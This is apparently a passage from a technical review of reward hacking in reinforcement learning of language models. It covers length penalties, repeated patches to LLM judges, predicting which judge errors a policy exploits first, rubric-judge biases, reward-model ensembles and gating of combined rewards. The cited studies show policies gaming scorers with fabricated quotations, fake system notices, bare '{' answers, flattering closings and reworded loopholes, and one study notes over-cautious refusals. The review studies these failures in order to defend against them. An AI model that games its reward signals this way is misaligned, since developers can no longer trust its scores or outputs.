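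A length penalty will probably affect how much confidence a policy expresses. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models write more when they are uncertain, because they qualify and elaborate. They also cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models score the same response higher when it is followed by a higher confidence score. Fein and colleagues found that reward models often rank hedged correct answers below plainly stated wrong ones. Under a length penalty, hedging therefore lowers the policy's reward in two ways, through its meaning and through the extra words.

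The same reward model also favours other features that a policy could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of it by Wang and colleagues (2026), who edited responses without changing their length. Wang and colleagues then scored both versions with the reward model and a leading language model. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model favoured 10 that the language model penalised. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. The audit did not cover stated confidence, and a policy doesn't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

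In an earlier experiment with the same kind of penalty, the remaining problem was over-cautious refusal, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues report, trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with PPO, a length penalty and a different reward model. GPT-4's preference for the trained policies' responses still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not measure whether the penalty made them more common, so this is weaker evidence than the GRPO experiment. Still, refusals are short, so they also get a higher reward under a length penalty.

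A length penalty also seemed likely to increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment (last row of the table). That experiment tested a different kind of sycophancy, whether the policy abandons a correct answer when a user asks if it is sure. The policy already did so 65% of the time before training, which left less room for an increase.

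Even the direction of the link between length and sycophancy depends on the setting. Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity became both more sycophantic and more verbose. A developer can't assume that a correlation in one set of responses will hold for another policy.

### The same fix with different reward models

Outcomes also vary under best-of-N selection. Lamparth and colleagues retested the two length corrections described earlier, Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' removal of a length direction. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses and compared the one the corrected reward scored highest with the one the original reward scored highest. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate of the corrected reward's choice against the original's on AlpacaEval prompts. A rate of 50% means no difference.

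| Reward model | Calibration by length | Length direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |

Calibration helped two reward models slightly, harmed two and made no clear difference to the fifth. Removing the length direction worked better than calibration for four models. It did more harm than calibration to AllenAI's model, even though it brought that model's correlation between reward and length closer to zero, so reducing dependence on length did not guarantee better selections.

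Most of these effects are small, and the win rate can shift with the length of the selected responses. The researchers also did not measure those responses for confidence, sycophancy or other features. The losses could therefore come from substitution or overcorrection, and the gains could be real or partly due to length or another unmeasured feature.

### Repeated patches to an LLM judge

The GRPO experiment applied a single fix. In practice, developers often notice a new exploit, patch it and continue training. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) did this in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. The LLM judge was the same Qwen model before training. It compared each prediction with what the person had actually said, and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including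 the same information.

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 for a policy that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first, but the predictions did not become more human. Two annotators compared 100 lines from each policy with the real ones, without knowing which was which. They picked the original model's line over the real one 36.5% of the time and never picked a line from the judge-trained policies.

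The average log-probability that the policies gave to the real replies also fell, from −3.56 before training to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it. This is weaker evidence than the human comparison because reinforcement learning often concentrates a policy on fewer responses, which can lower the probability of a particular human reply even without gaming.

The policies had learned several exploits:

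- writing very long replies
- repeating earlier lines word for word
- reaffirming details of the conversation for no reason
- asking unnecessary questions
- putting several alternative replies in brackets

Some of these make sense given the judge's criteria. For instance, a reply that includes several alternatives is more likely to contain the information in the real reply.

Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a length-based reward, but they write that this "introduced other hacks". This is direct evidence about learned scorers, though thin, because the reward came from a language model's judgement of free text. They don't say which exploits were new or how common each was before and after the patches. They also had no unpatched runs for comparison, so some of the later exploits might have appeared anyway with more training.

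They also found the exploits less effective against a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which they did not use for training because of its cost and rate limits. A policy trained against that judge might have found different exploits.

Replacing the judge worked in this case. Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the policy's reasoning according to how probable it made the real reply, and trained the policy to predict that reply. This policy's replies won 49.75% of comparisons with the real ones. The method needs a real human reply for every training example, so developers can't use it for many of the tasks they use reward models for.

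### Patches that change the wording but not the mechanism

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) automated the cycle of finding and patching exploits. They built 72 simulated rule systems, including 32 based on real regulations with later amendments removed. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model read the rules and scoring criteria and wrote a plan to score highly. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated the plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the results under fixed rules and calculated the score.

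Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, the system wrote a plain-language rule forbidding that loophole and added it to the policy's prompt. Plans that broke any of these rules received no reward. In the environments based on real regulations, the policy found loopholes that matched 61% of the amendments the researchers had removed.

In the pharmaceutical-patent environment, for example, each patch closed one way to delay generic competition, but delay itself still earned reward. The first patch stopped a drug maker from using successive 30-month legal delays against a generic competitor. Later patches restricted settlements that delayed the competitor, then limited the total protection a company could gain from reformulating a drug, and then restricted moving patients to a new version of the product.

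Liu, Mou and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments. The policy found 64 distinct loopholes in the patent environment, where the system added 58 patches, and 65 in an airline ticket environment, where it added 54. In the patent environment and a credit card environment, later plans kept the structure of earlier exploits but changed the wording to fit the patches. According to the researchers, this happened because many patches prohibited the visible form of an exploit without changing what the scoring system rewarded.

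The patches still helped somewhat. The policy kept finding loopholes during training, but scores peaked early in most of the five environments, and later plans that kept an old mechanism often scored poorly. Many of the policy's last attempts earned little or nothing, and in four environments no plan in the final round passed.

Larger penalties for bad outcomes delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed how many of the known loopholes the policy eventually found. The researchers tested this by multiplying the penalties by values from 0 to 20 across all 32 environments based on real regulations. In a separate test on three environments, a KL penalty also made little difference. The strongest defence was to make the policy's sampling less random, which reduced the share of known loopholes it found from 70% to 57%.

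This study bears only indirectly on learned reward models. Its simulator was a language model, but it applied a fixed scoring system rather than judging quality. When tested, the policy could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. The researchers take this as evidence that the policy was exploiting the written rules rather than the simulator's own preferences. A policy trained on a learned reward model, by contrast, exploits errors in the scorer's judgement.

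The training also encouraged the policy to search for new loopholes more strongly than ordinary preference training would, because a plan earned extra reward if it beat the best score so far and the policy could read every patch in its prompt. The closest equivalent among learned scorers is a rubric judge whose developers add a criterion after each exploit. If the new criterion bans a phrase like "as an expert" but the judge still gives credit for claims of authority, the policy can earn the same credit with different words.

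## Can the next exploit be predicted before training?

Developers usually learn which shortcut to patch by watching a policy exploit it. They could act sooner if they knew which of a judge's errors the policy would exploit first. They can't learn this by testing the judge alone, because a policy learns a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes appears in its outputs and the judge rewards it.

### Exposure

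Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions. For a judge $j$ and a pattern $f$, they calculate

$$r_{j,f} = \hat{p}_f \cdot \text{FPR}_{j,f}$$

The pattern's propensity, $\hat{p}_f$, is the share of the starting policy's responses that show it. The judge's false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Each training step in the experiments used 256 responses, so the expected number of rewarded responses with that pattern per step is $256\,r$. All exposures below are given in this form.

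The table shows two patterns from one of their runs. Both are bare claims that the answer is right, with no mathematics.

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credits "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Promises a proof from theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The judge accepts the second pattern about one and a half times as often as the first, but the policy produces the first pattern 3.6 times as often as the second. The policy exploited the first pattern, at step 60. In two other runs, the policy exploited the rarer pattern first because the judge accepted it three times as often as the more common one.

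The idea has a precedent in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which describes experiments with deliberate errors in a checker. The damage depended mainly on how often the policy already showed the rewarded behaviour and how well that behaviour aligned with the true reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that in those experiments, an error triggered by the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while the policy never exploited an error that fired only half the time. Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on errors that real judges already had.

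### Testing the prediction

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Lyu and colleagues used judges that compared the policy's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The paper covers 14 patterns of this kind, 13 of them from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025).

The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with examples of each pattern. They rotated these doses across three random seeds so that every pattern received every dose.

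They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward. The 36 main runs used seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges with hard and easy problems and the three seeds.
- Nine runs used three other judges, to see whether the findings transferred.
- Three control runs had no seeded patterns.

Every 10 steps, the researchers sampled one answer to each of 200 problems and measured the share that were wrong, showed a pattern, and fooled the judge. They dated exploitation from when this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks.

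Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In five, it had neither.

The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs are more convincing because each had its own starting policy and only two seeded patterns, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from propensity or from false-positive rate. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six.

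False-positive rate is still useful for rough screening. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, it separated the exploited patterns from the rest with an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Propensity matters most when a judge has several serious errors and a developer needs to know which one will be exploited first.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether policies will exploit it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small judge made it more accurate but easier to exploit in training. Lyu and colleagues trained identical starting policies against both versions. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

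Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, exploitation of a pattern with exposure $x$ began at about step $281/x^{1.03}$, or step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 68 for an exposure of 4. In all six further runs, exploitation began within the predicted range, but the ranges were wide (step 44 to 153 in one case) and it began about a third earlier than the central estimates.

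### What happened after a patch

Lyu and colleagues also simulated patches by repeating four of the runs on hard problems with a fixed rule that rejected every response showing one chosen pattern. The judge graded all other responses as before. They picked runs in which exposure and false-positive rate predicted different first exploits after the patch, and recorded the predictions before training.

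In two runs, blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often did not change which pattern the policy exploited first, because the policy had been learning a different one. A developer who tested only the judge would probably have chosen to block that same pattern.

In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy then exploited another pattern, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Checks were 10 steps apart, so chance could account for part of these delays.

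Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, and false-positive rate predicted it in none. Exposure failed in one of the runs where the original exploit was blocked. The pattern with the highest remaining exposure was a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of all the starting policy's responses, so the notice earned little more than an average response and didn't spread. The policy instead exploited the pattern that ranked third.

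The result resembles bias substitution, but it doesn't require the two shortcuts to be correlated. Patterns compete for the same responses, and the first one to spread crowds out the others. Blocking it lets the next one spread. The timing formula suggests that a single patch may gain little time. If the highest exposure is 4 and the next is 3, blocking the first pattern would delay exploitation from about step 68 to step 91.

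### Why a later exploit can take over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but not the ones after it. In six runs the policy later exploited a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first.

This happens because GRPO compares each response with its group's average, which changes as an exploit spreads. At the start, the judge accepts about 22% of all responses, so both patterns in the table above easily beat the average, and the more frequent one collects more reward. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the average approaches that pattern's 61% acceptance rate, and producing it brings almost no further advantage. A pattern with 90% acceptance still beats the average by 29 points.

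In one run with these patterns, the first took hold at step 50. The second, whose exposure at the start was only 0.89, took hold at step 70 and had replaced the first by the end of training. In the other run, the policy had stopped producing the second pattern by then, so the first remained. For one pattern to replace another, therefore, the judge must accept it more often and the policy must still produce it occasionally.

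### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time. On easy problems, which it solved about 76% of the time, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 were not exploited.

Suppose a judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses to a prompt, giving each accepted response a reward of 1 and the others 0. After GRPO's normalisation, the reward for an accepted response, called its advantage, is

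$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted response has an advantage of 2.5 if the judge accepts only one response in eight, but 0.35 if it accepts seven. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so a successful exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

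Rejected attempts also matter, because a pattern's average advantage is proportional to its false-positive rate minus $q$. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time is well above average on hard problems. On easy problems, where the judge accepts 65% of all attempts, the same pattern is slightly below average and GRPO would discourage it. Replacing the false-positive rate in the exposure formula with its difference from $q$, suitably scaled, raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993.

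Exploits can still spread quickly on easy tasks. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts that met several stated requirements, with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". The word reached half of the responses at step 58 when the reward was the average over all the requirements, which the model could improve gradually. It reached half at step 38 when the model had to meet every requirement at once, which it almost never did, and at step 47 when only the easiest requirement counted, which every response met.

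The two results are compatible because the exploits differ. A lone "{" replaces the answer, so training favours correct answers over it when they are common. The word "silver" can appear in a good answer, and when every answer earns full marks for the task, the bonus is the only difference in reward for training to reinforce. A favoured word or a flattering closing line is more like "silver", so developers should look for such shortcuts on very easy prompts as well as very hard ones.

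### How far the prediction reaches

Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They looked only for 14 known patterns, so an exploit outside that list would have had no exposure score. They also created the propensities themselves, and in the main runs, seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Other model families may behave differently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models generalised a propensity to cheat on coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models.

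The exposure needed for exploitation will also vary. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. But Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, where it initially appeared in 0.16% of responses, or about 0.2 responses per step in a batch of 128. With a learning rate 100 times higher than in the main runs, the word spread to 48% of responses by step 100. Low exposure therefore delays an exploit, and the length of the delay depends on the training settings.

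Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found the same dependence in 325 runs on coding problems whose tests had known loopholes. Policies that cheated more often at the start didn't always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. The order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate all affected the timing. This is consistent with the exposure results, which rank patterns within a single run, where those settings are the same for every pattern. To compare different training plans, Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to 10 runs of a small model. The simulator predicted the typical onset for a larger model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each plan.

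### Injected biases in a rubric judge

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts in free text that are subtler than easily recognised junk like "{". One LLM judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if it found one chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the total and used the first judge's score as an approximation of the true reward.

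They measured onset using two signals: the average gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and how common the shortcut was among the highest-scoring responses. They smoothed both signals and, for each of 12 combinations of thresholds, found the first step at which both passed their thresholds. They took the most common step as the onset and the earliest and latest as its range.

The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings. The odds ratio in the table describes the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the shortcut was more common in responses that did the task well. The last column gives the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task, followed by the score after training without the bias.

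| Bias and task | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly closings, medical | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 / 47.4 |
| Stock phrase, medical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 / 47.4 |
| Favoured words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 / 33.3 |
| Three-part format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 / 33.3 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 / 47.4 |
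| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 / 33.3 |

The policy tended to find a bias earlier when the shortcut accompanied good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a shortcut along with the good work, making it more common before the policy exploits it. The correlation comes from only six runs, and the researchers don't report how often each shortcut appeared at the start, so they can't separate this effect from the policy's initial propensity to use the shortcut. They think the policy didn't exploit the bias in the other two settings because it rarely produced the rewarded feature there.

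Once exploitation began, it usually grew quickly. The stock phrase in medical answers appeared in 20% of the highest-scoring responses at step 93 and 60% at step 111. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such growth. In its simplified model of training, the pull towards wrongly accepted responses increases with their share of all accepted responses, so an exploit can reinforce itself as it spreads. Other effects in the model can oppose this, so growth isn't guaranteed.

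The exception was the format bias, which rewarded a rigid three-part structure and took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the original model directly to produce each feature, it succeeded every time with the favoured words, 95% of the time with self-praise, and only 66% of the time with the format. The small model apparently had to learn to write the structure reliably before it could exploit the bias fully. A larger model might not need that time, so slow growth in a small test run is weak evidence that a format bias is safe.

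### Which shortcuts to close first

Neither study compared different orders of patching, but their results suggest that developers should first rank the known shortcuts by exposure, measured on the policy they are about to train and the prompts they will use. They can give lower priority to patterns, such as the fake system notice, that the judge accepts no more often than an average response. For shortcuts that add to a score instead of replacing the answer, the size of the bonus also matters. When Wang, Hao and colleagues doubled the bonus for the stock phrase from 0.5 to 1, onset moved from step 91 to step 70.

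Closing only the top shortcut gains little time. It is better to close every shortcut predicted to emerge during the planned training run, with a generous margin because the timing estimates are rough. The next priority is the rarer patterns that the judge accepts most often, since these can take over later.

The order in which developers fix biases should also depend on the likely damage. Self-praise was the last bias the policy exploited on both tasks, but it lowered the score by 11.3 points on the medical benchmark and 9.6 on the instruction benchmark, while the other biases each lowered it by 3 to 6. These are single runs, but a developer who planned a long training run and fixed only the biases exploited early would have missed the most damaging one.

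Developers can also reduce exposure by making the policy less likely to produce the pattern, without changing the judge. In the run in the first table, 40 seeded examples out of 2,000 were enough to make a pattern the first exploit, and the three control runs without seeded examples had no exploitation. Removing such examples from the fine-tuning data could delay an exploit even if the judge still accepts it. Any later change to that data can alter the ranking, so developers would need to measure propensity again before the next run.

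## How do several rewards or scorers work when combined?

A policy can exploit a shortcut only if its scorer rewards that shortcut, so one defence is to add a second scorer that doesn't. This helps when the scorers make different mistakes. But developers must combine the scores into a single number for training, and a poor rule for this can produce a worse policy than a single reward would.

### Five ways to combine scores

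Write $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the scores that $n$ scorers give to one response. The main rules are:

- Mean: $\bar{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$.
- Minimum: $\min_i r_i$, which is high only if every scorer gives a high score.
- Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation: $\bar{r} - k s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $k$ sets the charge for disagreement.
- Weighted sum with penalties: $\sum_i w_i r_i - \sum_j \lambda_j c_j$, where each $c_j$ measures an unwanted feature, such as excess length.
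- Gate: $g \cdot R$, where $g$ is 1 if the response passes a check and 0 if it fails, and $R$ is a combination of the other scores. WALAR's language check works in much the same way.

Suppose scorers A, B and C mark out of 10. Without errors, all three would give an honest response 6 and a padded exploit 5. The table shows the combined rewards for three kinds of error when $k = 1$, with the honest response first in each pair. The weighted sum gives C twice the weight of A or B and subtracts one point from the exploit for exceeding a word limit. The gate sets the reward to the mean of A and B if C gives at least 5.5.

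| Rule | A gives the exploit 10 | C gives the honest response 4 | All three give the exploit 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 6.0 / 6.7 | 5.3 / 5.0 | 6.0 / 8.0 |
| Minimum | 6.0 / 5.0 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 6.0 / 8.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 6.0 / 4.3 | 4.4 / 5.0 | 6.0 / 8.0 |
| Weighted sum with penalty | 6.0 / 5.3 | 5.0 / 4.0 | 6.0 / 7.0 |
| Gate | 6.0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6.0 / 8.0 |

The mean fails when one scorer overrates the exploit by enough. The minimum and the disagreement penalty withstand that error, but a single harsh score for the honest response makes them rank the exploit above it. The gate also fails in the second column, because neither response gets any reward, so training has no signal about which was better.

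The weighted sum gets the first two columns right only because the exploit is long enough to be penalised. Without the penalty, the exploit would score higher in the first column and tie in the second.

Every rule fails when all three scorers share the error. A penalty of more than 2 points would make the weighted sum work, but only against exploits that use extra words. A gate would also work if its check didn't share the scorers' weakness, and a check against an answer key might not share it.

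### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained to judge the same thing. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2023 argument by Coste and colleagues that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested the idea with human preference labels instead of synthetic ones and found that ensembles reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

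They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch on general text at each of three sizes, using a different random seed for each copy. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Each ensemble had five members, which differed either in their pretraining seed or only in their fine-tuning seed.

Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but when used to pick the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N selection with a single model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of models with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds.

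Those win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensemble members' errors. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more hacking under reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did.

The rule for combining the scores mattered less than the choice of models. The mean was usually best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Rules that rank the models' scores also need an adjustment, because Bradley–Terry training allows all of a model's scores for a prompt to shift by a constant, which can differ between models. The lowest score could then come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that pulls the scores of the two responses in each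 pair towards a sum of zero.

Some exploits earned high scores from every reward model in the ensemble. When an assistant was trained against the ensemble, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the training data, only about 8% of preferred answers had that format, and the share was about the same for rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

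The members shared these errors because they were trained on the same comparisons. If the data contain few long lists, they do little to correct a model that overrates such lists, and models with similar designs and training tend to extrapolate in the same way. Optimisation then moves the policy towards responses that all the members overrate. Because the members agree about those responses, a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

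Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) have since proved this pattern in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. If developers independently train $n$ reward models with the same process and average them, the effect of the models' individual errors shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The policy approaches the one that the average reward model from that process would produce, including any bias the models share. The paper contains no experiments with ensembles.

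### How an extra reward can take over

Developers also combine rewards for different qualities, such as correctness and brevity. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show that combining them can ruin a policy even if each reward accurately measures its intended quality. This can happen when the extra reward is easier to earn than the main one.

Their theory compares two strategies. The brief strategy always earns the brevity reward, and with probability $\eta$ its answer is also correct. The careful strategy earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it earns only the correctness reward with probability $\rho$, and nothing if it fails. If each reward is worth 1 point and the developer adds them, the brief strategy's expected lead is

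$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the careful strategy is correct 91% of the time and earns 1.01 points on average. The brief strategy is correct 10% of the time but earns 1.10 points on average, because it always gets the easy point.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update leads to the brief strategy from any starting point. The proof covers every rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, gives a positive score for earning either one alone, and gives at least as much for earning both. In one calculation, the policy began with the careful strategy at 45% and the brief one at 5%. It became more careful before switching to the brief strategy, so early gains in correctness don't rule out a later collapse.

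Giving brevity less weight would reverse the expected lead in this example, but this is unreliable under GRPO. When every response to a hard prompt is wrong, the rewards within the group differ only in brevity, and GRPO's normalisation gives a bonus of 0.1 the same effect as a bonus of 1.

### A gate based on the most trusted reward

Their defence, trust-anchored gating, first chooses one reward as the anchor and then pays the others only when a response earns the anchor reward:

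1. Train a separate copy of the starting policy on each reward alone, for 300 steps in the experiments.
2. Let each copy answer held-out prompts, and measure how much more probable its text is under the copy than under the starting policy. The average per token is the copy's drift.
3. Make the reward with the smallest drift the anchor, and discard the copies.
4. Train the starting policy on the gated reward

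$$R = R_{\text{anchor}} \cdot \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

where the $R_k$ are the other rewards and each $\lambda_k$ sets how much one of them matters. With correctness as the anchor, brevity as the only other reward and $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is. A correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short one earns 1.

The idea behind the second step is that an easily exploited reward teaches the copy a behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows. The method has to measure drift on the copy's own text, because the starting policy's text would rarely contain that behaviour. In experiments with Qwen models, copies trained on extra rewards drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so the method always chose correctness. In one case, it would have chosen brevity if it had measured drift on the starting policy's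 text.

### What happened in the experiments

Li and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on difficult maths problems, using a program to check correctness. They added a synthetic reward for either keeping the response under 200 tokens or giving a negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that a policy solved in at least one of four attempts.

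| Reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 extra | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Trust-anchored gate | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

With equal weights, the brevity reward produced nine-token guesses with no working, and the other reward made nearly every answer negative. Reducing the added reward's weight to 0.1 prevented this collapse in only one of the four cases. A weak KL penalty didn't prevent it, and a strong one blocked almost all learning.

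The gate kept most of the gain in correctness. Compared with training on correctness alone, it shortened responses by 33% for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one, but lowered scores on the test in the table by 3 to 5 points.

The minimum also gives no reward for a wrong answer, yet it did much worse with the brevity reward, probably because it gives no reward for a correct long answer either. The starting policies wrote almost no answers that were both correct and short, so they received no reward for most of the problems they solved. The gate gives correct long answers half the full reward, which lets the policy learn to solve problems before it learns to be brief.

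The results were similar for programming, where the extra reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 59.3% of problems with the correctness reward alone, 35.0% with equal weights and 59.5% with the gate.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with equal weights and the negative-answer reward matched the correctness-only policy for most of the run. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, a collapse that would not have shown up in a shorter run. The gated policy finished at 71.1%.

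Rewarding brevity lowered accuracy more on two Llama models, where the gated policies reached 65.7% and 62.7%, compared with 76.6% for rewarding correctness alone. A competing method that adjusts the weight on brevity during training also kept accuracy above 60% on both models.

These experiments are strong evidence that an easy extra reward can displace a hard one. They are weaker evidence for using the gate with learned reward models, because the anchor was always a programmed check. A learned anchor could accept exploits, as scorer C does in the third column of the first example. The drift test might even favour a faulty reward model, because one that rewards padding may cause little drift if the starting policy already pads its answers.

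### Several rewards in image generation

Combining rewards had milder effects in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026), which trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. One reward, GenEval, checks whether an image contains what the prompt specified. When trained on GenEval alone, the generator drew the right objects but often simplified the composition and left out the background. Adding HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences between images, restored richer scenes.

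The second reward delayed the shortcuts and made them less severe, but the shortcuts could still dominate after long training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping training early. A KL penalty mainly slowed training. Runs with and without it showed similar faults once they reached the same reward.

Combining rewards also lowered the score on each reward. The newer generator scored 0.976 on GenEval when trained on that reward alone, and 0.924 when trained with equal weights on GenEval, HPS and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches its prompt. The evidence about shortcuts is a set of example images, with no count of how often each fault occurred.

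Li and colleagues' theory may explain why these rewards combined better than correctness and brevity did. An image can contain the right objects and also look good, which corresponds to a high $\eta$. The advantage of pursuing only the easier reward shrinks as $\eta$ approaches 1. HPS also penalised empty backgrounds, which GenEval did not penalise. Nobody has tested this explanation on the image generators.

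### Choosing a scorer for each task

A developer can choose a suitable scorer for each prompt instead of combining every score for every response. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with GPT-5, which picks a scorer from a library or adds one if nothing suits the task. GPT-5 can download a reward model from the public repository Hugging Face or write a program that checks a number, runs code or compares a translation with a reference. Each new scorer has to pass a check before it joins the library.

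The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of maths, programming, translation and conversation. When they used any one of three classifier-style reward models, which output a score without written reasoning, the policy's GSM8K score fell from 31.99% before training to 0.00%. GSM8K prompts asked for the answer after four hash marks and prompts from another maths benchmark asked for it in a LaTeX box, but the policies had learned to use the box for both.

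The policies therefore scored zero because they failed to follow the format, not because they had lost mathematical ability. On the benchmark that required a boxed answer, the same policies improved from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%. The reward models apparently gave too little weight to an instruction that a simple program could check.

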